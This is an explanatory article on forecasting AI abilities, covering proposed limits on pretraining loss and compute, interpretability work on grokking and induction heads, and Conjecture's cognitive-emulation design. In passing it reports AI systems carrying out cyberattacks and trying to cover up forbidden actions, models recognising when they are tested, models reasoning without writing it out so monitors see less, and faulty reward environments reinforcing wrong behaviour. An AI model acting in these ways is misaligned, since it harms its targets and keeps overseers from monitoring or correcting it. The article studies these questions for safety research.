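On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation for the missing break. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model that uses them well can score higher even if its base model is no better at predicting text. Both indices let models write at length, so their scores reflect this skill as well as loss.

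Suppose an index rises by 15 points every year. In the first year, 12 points come from better use of output tokens and 3 from lower loss, and in the second year the shares are reversed. The index's straight line would hide a sharp bend in the loss curve.

This explanation fits the equal losses in Kaplan's table, since o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can all reason at length before answering. But it also requires that gains from output tokens slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. That could have happened if OpenAI moved staff and computation from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its research papers. If it is right, an index would accelerate when both kinds of progress sped up together, and the loss curve alone could not show that they had.

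### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss alone

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could get around a limit on loss with little sacrifice, according to 机器之心's account of his reply. They normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss. By changing that schedule, they could finish with a higher loss and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. They could also raise the loss by adding other training goals or by letting the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing. Making a model look worse on an ability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

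Loss therefore has the same weakness as a test of ability. A high loss may mean only that the test did not suit the model, although a low loss does prove that the model predicts the text well. A limit based on loss depends on a high loss correctly indicating low ability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

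The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on small, cheap base models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with tasks and a rule for rewarding success. If a rule rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training will strengthen that behaviour. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

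Kaplan supports this with results from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising when it was being tested, which may partly explain its low score.

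Even without that problem, the audit only compares small and large base models after similar post-training. He worries that a developer facing a limit would combine a small base model with much more reinforcement learning, and the audit has no example of this.

OpenAI has evidence that lower loss also carries a risk. It found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he argues that better pretraining also produces better monitors, and he thinks limiting only pretraining is the greater risk. His argument depends on monitors improving at least as fast as the models they watch, which neither company has shown.

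Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement:

- Overall ability after post-training, using an index such as Epoch AI's.
- The ability to evade monitoring, using tests inside the company.
- The extent to which AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still oversee.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models as well. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait some days before using a new frontier model for AI research, so that evaluators can test it first. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

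These measures cover much of what loss leaves out, but an ability index only combines existing tests. It would not detect the unknown abilities that led Pachocki to propose a limit on loss, so there is a good case for tracking both loss and an ability index.

### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue if developers stopped lowering their loss. The 19 models had from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date:

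index score = c + p × loss + q × date

Here c, p and q are fitted constants, and q is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. The estimate of q was 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 per cent of their progress (interval 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued at a fixed loss. On that estimate, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

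Progress under a real limit could be faster than this, because developers would move effort from pretraining to post-training. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 in eleven months with almost no change in loss, which is more than three times Ivanov's rate. Some of that gain probably came from easy improvements that developers can make only once, but a limit on loss alone would not have slowed it.

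Differences between tokenizers would be easier to correct for. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim notes, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total error of 10 on the same line of code, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 14, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.71, although they predicted the line equally well. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam replied to this objection that the adjustment is not hard and that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Companies would also have to use the same text, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's published losses come from different code.

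Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that developers could easily raise their models' loss while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that sabotaging it on a known dataset would be easy. Evaluators with access to the models could measure loss on private text, after briefly training each model on that text's format. This would catch the simplest tricks, but a model that didn't learn by next-token prediction would need a different measure.

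Stein-Perlman's more basic objection is that a limit on finished models does not stop research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also warns that companies could spend a pause finding better ways to train. They could test new methods on small models and apply them all once the limit rose. If the break in OpenAI's curve does come from a backlog, a limit might produce the same pattern of a long flat stretch and then a steep fall.

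Pachocki's plan partly addresses this by calling for a series of limits. A company that had saved up improvements would soon reach the next limit and have to stop again. Developers can forecast loss well using scaling laws, so they could plan a training run that stays within the limit. But each limit needs a milestone that justifies going past it. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If no one does, developers would either stay at the first limit indefinitely or cross it without such evidence.

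### Limits on computation instead

Stein-Perlman would rather cap computation. Laws in California and New York already set a threshold of 10^26 operations in a training run, about 170 times what Chinchilla's training took. They use it to decide which models have to meet safety requirements, not to forbid larger ones.

Kaplan's reply shows that the threshold now identifies the most capable models poorly. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far fewer and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figures. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed more to recent gains in ability than larger runs have. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run.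 Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations.

A fixed threshold on computation also becomes looser as methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach a given loss, a run of 10^26 operations in two years' time would reach the loss that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today. A fixed limit on loss would not loosen this way, because it applies to the result of pretraining, however efficient the method. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers loss to computation alone for this reason.

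A cap on all the computation a company uses would be much stricter than a cap on each training run. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. A total cap would cover post-training, which a limit on loss does not restrict, and would slow the search for better algorithms during a pause. It would also be harder to evade by making a model look worse, because evaluators would count operations instead of judging the model. But a company could become more efficient within its allowance, at a rate that would depend on how much computation it takes to discover better methods.

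## Can a new ability be seen inside a network before it shows in behaviour?

Loss curves and test scores measure only a network's outputs. Mechanistic interpretability research explains those outputs by the computations inside the network, which researchers can inspect at any point in training. If a new ability forms there gradually, they might notice it while test scores are still flat. This is the best hope for Conjecture's idea that better understanding would let engineers foresee what a system can do. Researchers have watched abilities form gradually inside small networks before test scores rose, and in 2026 one researcher used a sign inside a network to forecast when an ability would appear.

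### How one network learned to add

A network sometimes memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network solves its task. The task was addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 minus 113). They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got the training pairs right, but it did badly on the other pairs until about its 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

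The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. The angle for a number a is w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by

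cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score 1.4.

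Nanda and colleagues tested this account, which is more complete than most explanations of a trained network, by editing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its answers clearly worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70 per cent.

They then went back through the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output contains only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory.

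| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling and the memorised answers fade |

The rotation method had been developing for about 8,000 passes before it appeared in the scores. The cause was weight decay, a common part of training that steadily shrinks a network's parameters. Rotation works with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised answers. The network never grokked when Nanda and colleagues trained it without weight decay or a similar pressure. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the network improved on old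 and new pairs together.

### Progress on a task with no partial credit

Barak, Edelman and colleagues had found similar hidden progress a year earlier (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022). They used parity tasks, the odd-or-even bit puzzles that Michaud and colleagues later used to test the quantization model. Nothing in the input marks which bits count. If 3 of 50 bits count, there are 19,600 possible trios, and a guess with two of the three bits right does no better than chance. Accuracy therefore can't show whether the network is getting closer to the right trio. In most of their networks, the error barely moved for a long time and then fell quickly.

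Training does not seem to have found the right combination by trying combinations at random. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million training runs did. A random search should also be faster in a wider network, which amounts to many searches at once, but beyond a certain width the extra size stopped helping.

Training favours the bits that matter from the start. Suppose a single artificial neuron has equal weights on five bits, two of which matter. The formula of Barak and colleagues gives a first adjustment of +0.19 to the weight on each bit that matters and −0.06 to each of the other weights, multiplied by the step size. One step hardly changes the neuron's output, but the differences between the weights build up over many steps.

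Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that shows why the final stage is so fast. When the answer depends on three bits, the network computes three weighted sums, each including one of those bits, and multiplies them together. Each important weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all the weights start at 1, the important ones reach 2 after 50 per cent of training, 10 after 90 per cent and 100 after 99 per cent. With many irrelevant bits in each sum, a weight of 2 makes almost no difference to the network's answers. They proved that when there are many bits, such a network has an error of at least 49 per cent for almost all of its training.

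### Induction heads

Arithmetic and parity are artificial tasks, but one jump in real language models has a well-understood mechanism. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

An induction head works with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed the current one last time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. A model that has read "The Dursleys" in *Harry Potter* can therefore complete the name when "The Durs" appears again. The circuit also causes new mistakes. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" once they had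 induction heads, because the passage had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

Olsson and colleagues connected these heads to in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 until models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and about 0.4 after 5 billion. This means the typical probability of the right token was at most 16 per cent higher at the later position before the change, and about 49 per cent higher after it. Induction heads formed in the same period. Repetition is so common in text that the change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which a single skill hardly ever does.

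Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models normally develop little in-context learning, and they can't form the circuit because it needs heads in two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each token carried some information about the one before it, one-layer models developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier. They also removed induction heads from trained models, and small models made only of attention heads lost almost all their in-context learning.

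The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each from which to tell when changes happened. The models may have learned at that moment to combine their layers, which would make several other mechanisms possible at the same time as induction heads. In-context learning also covers more than copying. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that a different set of heads lets models pick up a task from a few examples.

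### Explaining a jump after it has happened

These findings explain jumps well, but they don't yet forecast them. Nanda and colleagues could define their two measures only because they had found the five frequencies in the finished network. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from the 56 available, so someone watching the run for the first time wouldn't have known which to track. The researchers also measured how far the network concentrated on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones, but that measure rose sharply during cleanup, when accuracy was already jumping.

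A steadily improving measure also doesn't show how much improvement is needed before the ability appears in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

The measure that Barak and colleagues used is less open to this objection. They tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which doesn't require knowing which bits count. With it, they could tell a network that was learning from one they had trained on random labels. But the measure shows only that a network is learning something, not what it is learning, which a developer would need to know to identify dangerous abilities.

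Induction heads have a different problem as a warning sign, since they form at the same time as the ability they explain. A forecaster would need something that forms earlier.

### Forecasts made in advance

Developmental interpretability looks for early signs of new abilities by comparing copies of a network saved during training. Much of it draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in systems where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Its main tool, the local learning coefficient, reflects how freely the parameters can change without raising the loss. Researchers can use it to detect that a network is reorganising even if they don't know what the network is learning.

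*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied a version of this tool to individual heads in a two-layer language model and found that two induction heads formed several thousand training steps apart. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the tokens that such a model processes, and the map grew thicker in one direction as the induction circuit formed. Both studies describe a finished training run in detail, but neither result is a forecast.

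Aoyama and colleagues did find a formula that gives a date before training begins. The number of updates (adjustments of the parameters) before induction heads appear is roughly

T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of passages the model reads per update, C is the length of each passage in tokens, and T is a constant of about 570,000. Doubling B means 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more text. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the results, but the formula had been fitted to those same results. The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't distinguish a run that is ahead of schedule from one that is behind.

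Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and recorded when each became good at predicting repeated text. An alarm went off when the previous-token head, which the induction circuit needs before it can work, reached a certain strength. The median warning was 975 steps, or roughly the last 15 per cent of the time the ability took to appear. A threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

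Howe then published the forecasting rule and tested it, unchanged, on new networks. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Test | What was different | Runs that fell inside the forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Random seed only | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 |
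| Third blind test | A new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The first result is the weakest evidence because the 30 original runs all gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a fixed guess of step 6,525 would have been off by at most 875 steps. The blind tests are better evidence because they used different training conditions.

Howe also looked for conditions in which the rule would fail. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. A proportional rule worked better. The ability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so after an alarm at step 10,000 it would be expected between steps 11,100 and 13,600. Howe used this version in the third blind test.

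Howe also tested the alarm for false warnings. It gave none in networks that could not learn induction because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps for another reason, and with this language the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring early signs of copying in the network's behaviour as well removed these false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning.

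These failures show that the forecast depends heavily on knowing the mechanism. A previous-token head alone shows only that the previous token is useful for something. In separate experiments on grokking, Howe tried a signal that required no knowledge of what the network was learning. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a new test it raised false alarms and turned out to be mainly detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

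Some evidence comes from larger models. In seven sets of saved copies from three public model families, the previous-token head always appeared before the copying ability. OLMo-2 had the head but not the ability after 1 billion tokens, and had both in the next copy Howe examined, at 21 billion. With copies this far apart, Howe could confirm the order but couldn't test a forecast of when the ability would appear.

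Howe's work is the clearest demonstration so far that understanding a circuit can help predict an ability. But it covers only one ability in tiny networks, and researchers had known that ability's precursor for years. Howe points out that most worrying abilities have no known precursor. Frontier developers also usually train a model only once, and have no collection of similar models in which the ability never appeared.

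### Some jumps may give no warning

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses mathematically how a single attention head learns to copy. Standard heads use a function called softmax to divide their attention between tokens. In a simpler head without softmax, attention first spreads evenly over the earlier tokens and then shifts smoothly towards copying. With softmax, copying appears abruptly once there is enough training data, and nothing measurable changes beforehand.

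This doesn't contradict Howe's result, because the theory describes one head, while the induction circuit needs two, and one can form well before the other. But it means closer monitoring won't always give a warning. The theory also derives the amount of data at which copying should appear, so a developer with a good enough theory could predict a jump that monitoring would miss.

### What interpretability researchers now aim for

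Work on frontier models has moved away from complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

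One reason for the change is that investigators urgently need to know what led Claude and other systems to carry out cyberattacks on real targets and try to cover up forbidden actions. Monitors also have less written reasoning to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), whose first author is Neel Nanda, describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called Anthropic's research on whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognises when it is being tested an influential example of this approach. Nanda no longer makes full understanding the main goal, though he led the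 study of modular addition, one of the strongest demonstrations of it.

These tools mostly help developers see what an existing model is doing. Lindsey's team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, but that is different from predicting which abilities a larger model will gain.

The case for full understanding is still reasonable. Researchers can read and change every number inside a network, which gives them far better access than biologists have to a brain. Research on modular addition showed that training can produce an algorithm people can work out and check. Olsson and colleagues, who wanted eventually to reverse-engineer frontier models, argued that small and large models probably share mechanisms, because measurements of induction heads and in-context learning change smoothly with size. Aoyama's formula, which does not depend on model size, fits this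 view. The research on modular addition took a lot of manual work, but AI systems may be able to do more of it. Developers also remain interested in the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, a startup whose staff includes interpretability researchers.

Progress so far is limited. The modular-addition network had only one layer and learned only one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, describes how to detect a sudden change in training, measure it, trace it to particular components and explain it. Its worked example is still the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues had described more than four years earlier. Even a complete explanation of a finished model, which might support a proof about that model's limits, would not show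 what the next model will learn.

### What a theory of new abilities would need

A theory that predicts which abilities come next would have to list the skills that the training data can teach, the order in which networks learn them, and how they depend on one another. The quantization model assumes that a list of skills exists but doesn't identify the skills on it.

Researchers have found part of the link between training data and the ability to copy. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how often it was followed by the same token as before. When one token in ten was a repeat, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not if it followed 20 per cent of the time or less. A developer could measure both quantities before training, but Aoyama and colleagues knew to measure repetition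 only because researchers had already discovered induction heads.

Networks can learn abilities in a regular order. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes transformers that learn to solve algebra problems from examples in their input. The transformers went through the same sequence of stages across random seeds and training settings. They first learned where the equals signs and commas go, and soon afterwards that combining two elements of a group always gives another element of that group. They learned methods for finding the right element later and more gradually.

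An ability can appear suddenly even if its parts improve slowly, because the parts depend on one another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction circuit into five steps. The first head finds the previous token and copies it. The second reads the right information, matches it with the current token and copies the result to the output. These steps form three groups that interact during training, and the circuit fails if any of them is missing. As in Barak's simplified network, improving one part achieves little until the others work.

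A developer who knew these dependencies would know what to monitor. If an ability needs three parts and two are already in place, the developer can watch for the third. Researchers can now do roughly this for copying, after several years of work by many teams. Breaking into a company's network probably depends on far more parts, and a developer would have to identify the important ones before the ability appeared. For an ability that nobody has thought of, the list of skills would have to come from the training data, and no existing theory can produce such a list.

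## How would a system be built so that its abilities are known in advance?

In 2023, Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation (CoEm), an approach meant to avoid the problem of explaining trained networks by relying on them as little as possible. The aim was AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture credited the underlying ideas to several other researchers and organisations.

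"Emulation" can also mean copying a particular person's brain into a computer. People who consider such a copy safe trust the person and the copying process, since nobody would understand the copy. Conjecture calls this kind of copying physical emulation and proposes "logical" emulation instead, which reproduces the steps of human reasoning. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it has the same effects as human reasoning and doesn't "leak".

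Engineers normally work with an abstraction of each part, a simplified description of what it does that lets them ignore how it works inside. The abstraction leaks if the part does something the description leaves out. For example, a part meant to summarise documents might also obey instructions hidden in them. An engineer who relied on the description would then be wrong about what the whole system could do.

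Conjecture compares its approach to Rust, a programming language that by default rules out certain errors in how a program uses memory. Programmers who need to go beyond those rules mark that code "unsafe", so everyone knows where the guarantee stops. Conjecture wants to similarly mark Magic, its word for computation that works without anyone knowing how. The term covers most of modern machine learning and much of human intuition. Conjecture expects to need some Magic, but would use as little as possible and record where and why it was used.

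The comparison with Rust is weak because Rust's compiler automatically checks unmarked code against precise rules, while no comparable program can confirm that a neural network does only what its description allows. Engineers can mark the Magic to show where their understanding ends, but they still won't know how much the marked part can do.

### From understood parts to a limit

Suppose a system for writing software has one part that turns a request into a specification, another that writes the code and a third that tests it. The parts exchange only text and code that people can read. If the system solves twice as many problems after an update, engineers can put the old parts back one at a time until the gain disappears. They can't do this with a larger language model, because training sets all of its parameters together.

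Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, described such a system on the Clearer Thinking podcast (*Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, 2023). A user who asked for a program would also get a record of the decisions behind it and the evidence for each, and could ask for more detail at any point. Leahy thinks this record has to come from the steps that led to the answer, and that a chatbot's explanation of its own answer can't replace it, because asking again often produces a completely different explanation.

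Leahy points to ordinary computers as evidence that this is possible. He doesn't know in detail how his own works, but the thousands of people who designed and built it had to explain their parts to one another. So people can produce very complicated technology in which someone can follow every step. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain and make an explicit case only later. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that reproducing human intuition in clean, understandable parts would take about 50 years of research, and he would use language models for intuition instead. But he thinks people overestimate the role of intuition in science, because scientists share most of their work in words, which carry very little information.

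If engineers know what each part does and can see every connection, they can trace any gain in ability to a new or changed part, a new connection or more running time. But they can know why a system improved without knowing how much further it could improve. To set an upper bound, they also need a way to calculate the most that the parts could do together, which Conjecture's published descriptions don't include.

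Conjecture doesn't claim that the resulting system would be aligned, meaning that it would reliably do what its users want even when they make a mistake. Leahy said that if a user asked to be shot in the foot, an aligned system would refuse, whereas a CoEm system would take off the whole leg. The design also wouldn't prevent misuse. Conjecture's claims assume a careful user, and where the proposal says that the design would limit a system, a footnote corrects this to "allow the user to limit" it. Conjecture hoped that people would use such systems to speed up research on aligning more powerful ones.

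### What chess does to the argument

Conjecture's own example, Deep Blue, suggests a drawback of its approach. The IBM computer, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on chess knowledge that people had put into it by hand. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented twenty years later, learned by playing against itself. In a footnote, Conjecture concedes that AlphaZero is far stronger and in some sense simpler, and it expects its own approach to reach advanced AI more slowly. A commenter on Conjecture's post argued that a CoEm system would be harder to build than any other kind of advanced AI. The commenter wrote that researchers had tried something similar before deep learning and that it hadn't worked until they switched to "Magic".

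Deep Blue is also a problem for the idea that understanding a system keeps it at a human level. Its engineers knew how it evaluated a position, and each evaluation was much cruder than a grandmaster's. But it could evaluate about 200 million positions a second, which was enough to beat the best human player.

When Greenberg pointed out that Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess, Leahy withdrew the phrase "no smarter than a human" and said that a CoEm system should solve problems the way humans solve them. This would exclude Deep Blue, since no human can consider 200 million positions. The limit on the system's abilities therefore comes from restricting it to human methods. Understanding the parts helps engineers check that the system keeps to those methods, but doesn't by itself limit what the system can do.

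Human methods contain Magic too. Another commenter, an amateur chess player, reported looking only a few moves ahead and relying mostly on a feeling for good moves, which came from playing and solving puzzles and was hard to put into words. The commenter thought that AlphaZero, which combines a learned judgement of positions with a search through possible moves, played much the same way. If that is right, a program that was good at chess for the same reasons people are would look more like AlphaZero than like Deep Blue, with an opaque network at its centre. But AlphaZero is far better than any human, so a human-like method alone doesn't keep a program at a human level. The engineers would also have to limit how good its learned judgement became and how many moves it could examine.

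The abilities of the network that supplies the intuition are therefore still unknown in advance. A small network trained for one job should be easier to test than a general language model, but engineers would still have to test it to find out what it can do.

### What Conjecture has published since

Conjecture withheld the technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Several readers complained that this left nothing to evaluate, and one called the proposal a wish, not a research agenda. In March 2023, three readers published *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, asking for an example experiment, for past systems that were both powerful and understandable, and for an explanation of how Conjecture would reduce Magic. Conjecture replied that it would publish a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A commenter later asked whether it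 still intended to write the post.

Leahy answered some of the questions in interviews that spring. In July, Conjecture published a short description of the design, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). Engineers would build a library of "macros", reusable procedures that each do a task at a human level, supported by small models trained for specific purposes. A larger system, with a person in the loop, would build a new module for any human-level task that needed one. Conjecture said it would avoid autonomous agents, large black boxes, scaling without a cap, and training that shapes a system's behaviour from start to finish through a process nobody understands.

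Conjecture wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the only AI architecture that bounds what a system can do, but it reported no test of that bound. In December 2024, the company published a roadmap under a new name, "Cognitive Software".

The original proposal suggested one test. CoEm systems should be able to replace the people in any safety scheme that includes them, without breaking the scheme or greatly changing its behaviour. Conjecture called this a good way to tell a CoEm system from "slightly fancier unaligned AGI". The test would be useful, but it could show only that the system did the job about as well as a person, not that it could do no better. To test that limit, Conjecture would have to publish a ceiling for some task and let outsiders try to exceed it by rearranging the system's parts.

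### Weak parts can make a strong whole

Suppose a language model gets a certain programming problem right in 5 per cent of its attempts, and a test program can tell whether an answer is correct. The model alone usually fails, and the test program can't write code at all. A few more lines of code can ask the model again and again until an answer passes. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

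1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 60, this is 1 − 0.046, or about 95 per cent.

| Chance of success per attempt | 60 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain depends on the checker. Without it, 60 attempts would contain about three right answers, but an answer picked at random would still be right only 5 per cent of the time. An imperfect checker gives a smaller gain. If it accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right 84 per cent of the time. For a model that succeeds in only 0.1 per cent of its attempts, that figure drops to 9 per cent, because the wrong answers the checker accepts far outnumber the right ones.

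The effect is much larger if a task has many steps and the checker can test each one. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 5 per cent chance of success at each, it would complete the task about once in 10^26 runs with one attempt per step. With up to 60 attempts at each step, the system finishes 39 per cent of the time. With up to 100, it finishes 89 per cent of the time and needs at most 2,000 attempts in all. Someone who had tested only the model would have concluded that the task was practically impossible.

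Real attempts are not fully independent. A model may score 5 per cent on a set of problems because it always solves one in twenty and never solves the others, in which case repeated attempts would not raise its score. Repetition helps only with tasks where the model's results vary between attempts. For GPT-5, these were about a third of METR's tasks near the model's time horizon.

This example partly supports Conjecture. Every part is simple to describe, and an engineer who knows the model's success rate and trusts the checker can calculate what the system will do. To keep the chance of success below 10 per cent, the engineer could allow two attempts at a success rate of 5 per cent, or 105 at 0.1 per cent. The engineer can set this bound because they know how the parts combine.

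The calculation is easy only because the system repeats one part on one fixed problem. With a library of 100 macros, there are ten billion ways to run five in a row, and the result of each can change what the next one does. Engineers could understand all 100 and still never have considered a dangerous sequence. One commenter on the original post made a similar point about any design with many components. Such a design isn't automatically easier to understand or control than a single network, so its builders have to show that it is.

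AutoGPT, a program from 2023, shows that readable steps guarantee little. It puts GPT-4 in a loop that makes plans, searches the web, stores notes and decides what to do next. The plans are in English, and by default a person has to approve each command, so it has much in common with Conjecture's design. The main difference is that AutoGPT is built around a large general model. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that he expects a system of this type, though not this version, to end the world. He also conceded that the same kind of loop would break a CoEm system's bound, saying "you die" if someone puts AutoGPT around one and tells it to build nanotechnology.

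### What a bound on the whole must include

A bound on each part is therefore not enough. A bound on the whole system also has to state the conditions under which it holds:

- How many attempts the system may make, and how much computation it may use in total.
- Which checkers and tools it can reach. Some checkers come free, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.
- Which parts may pass results to which others, and who may change this.
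- What the system may remember, learn or add to itself.
- How many copies may run at once, and how fast.

Learning may be the hardest of these to limit. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* compares a CoEm system to a two-year-old. Fully understanding the child's brain would show what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. One of the three writers adds that people and advanced AI systems can both carry out any computation in principle, so what matters is whether they can finish a task in a reasonable time with few enough errors. Predicting how error rates fall with experience seems to this writer about as hard for an understandable system as for any other.

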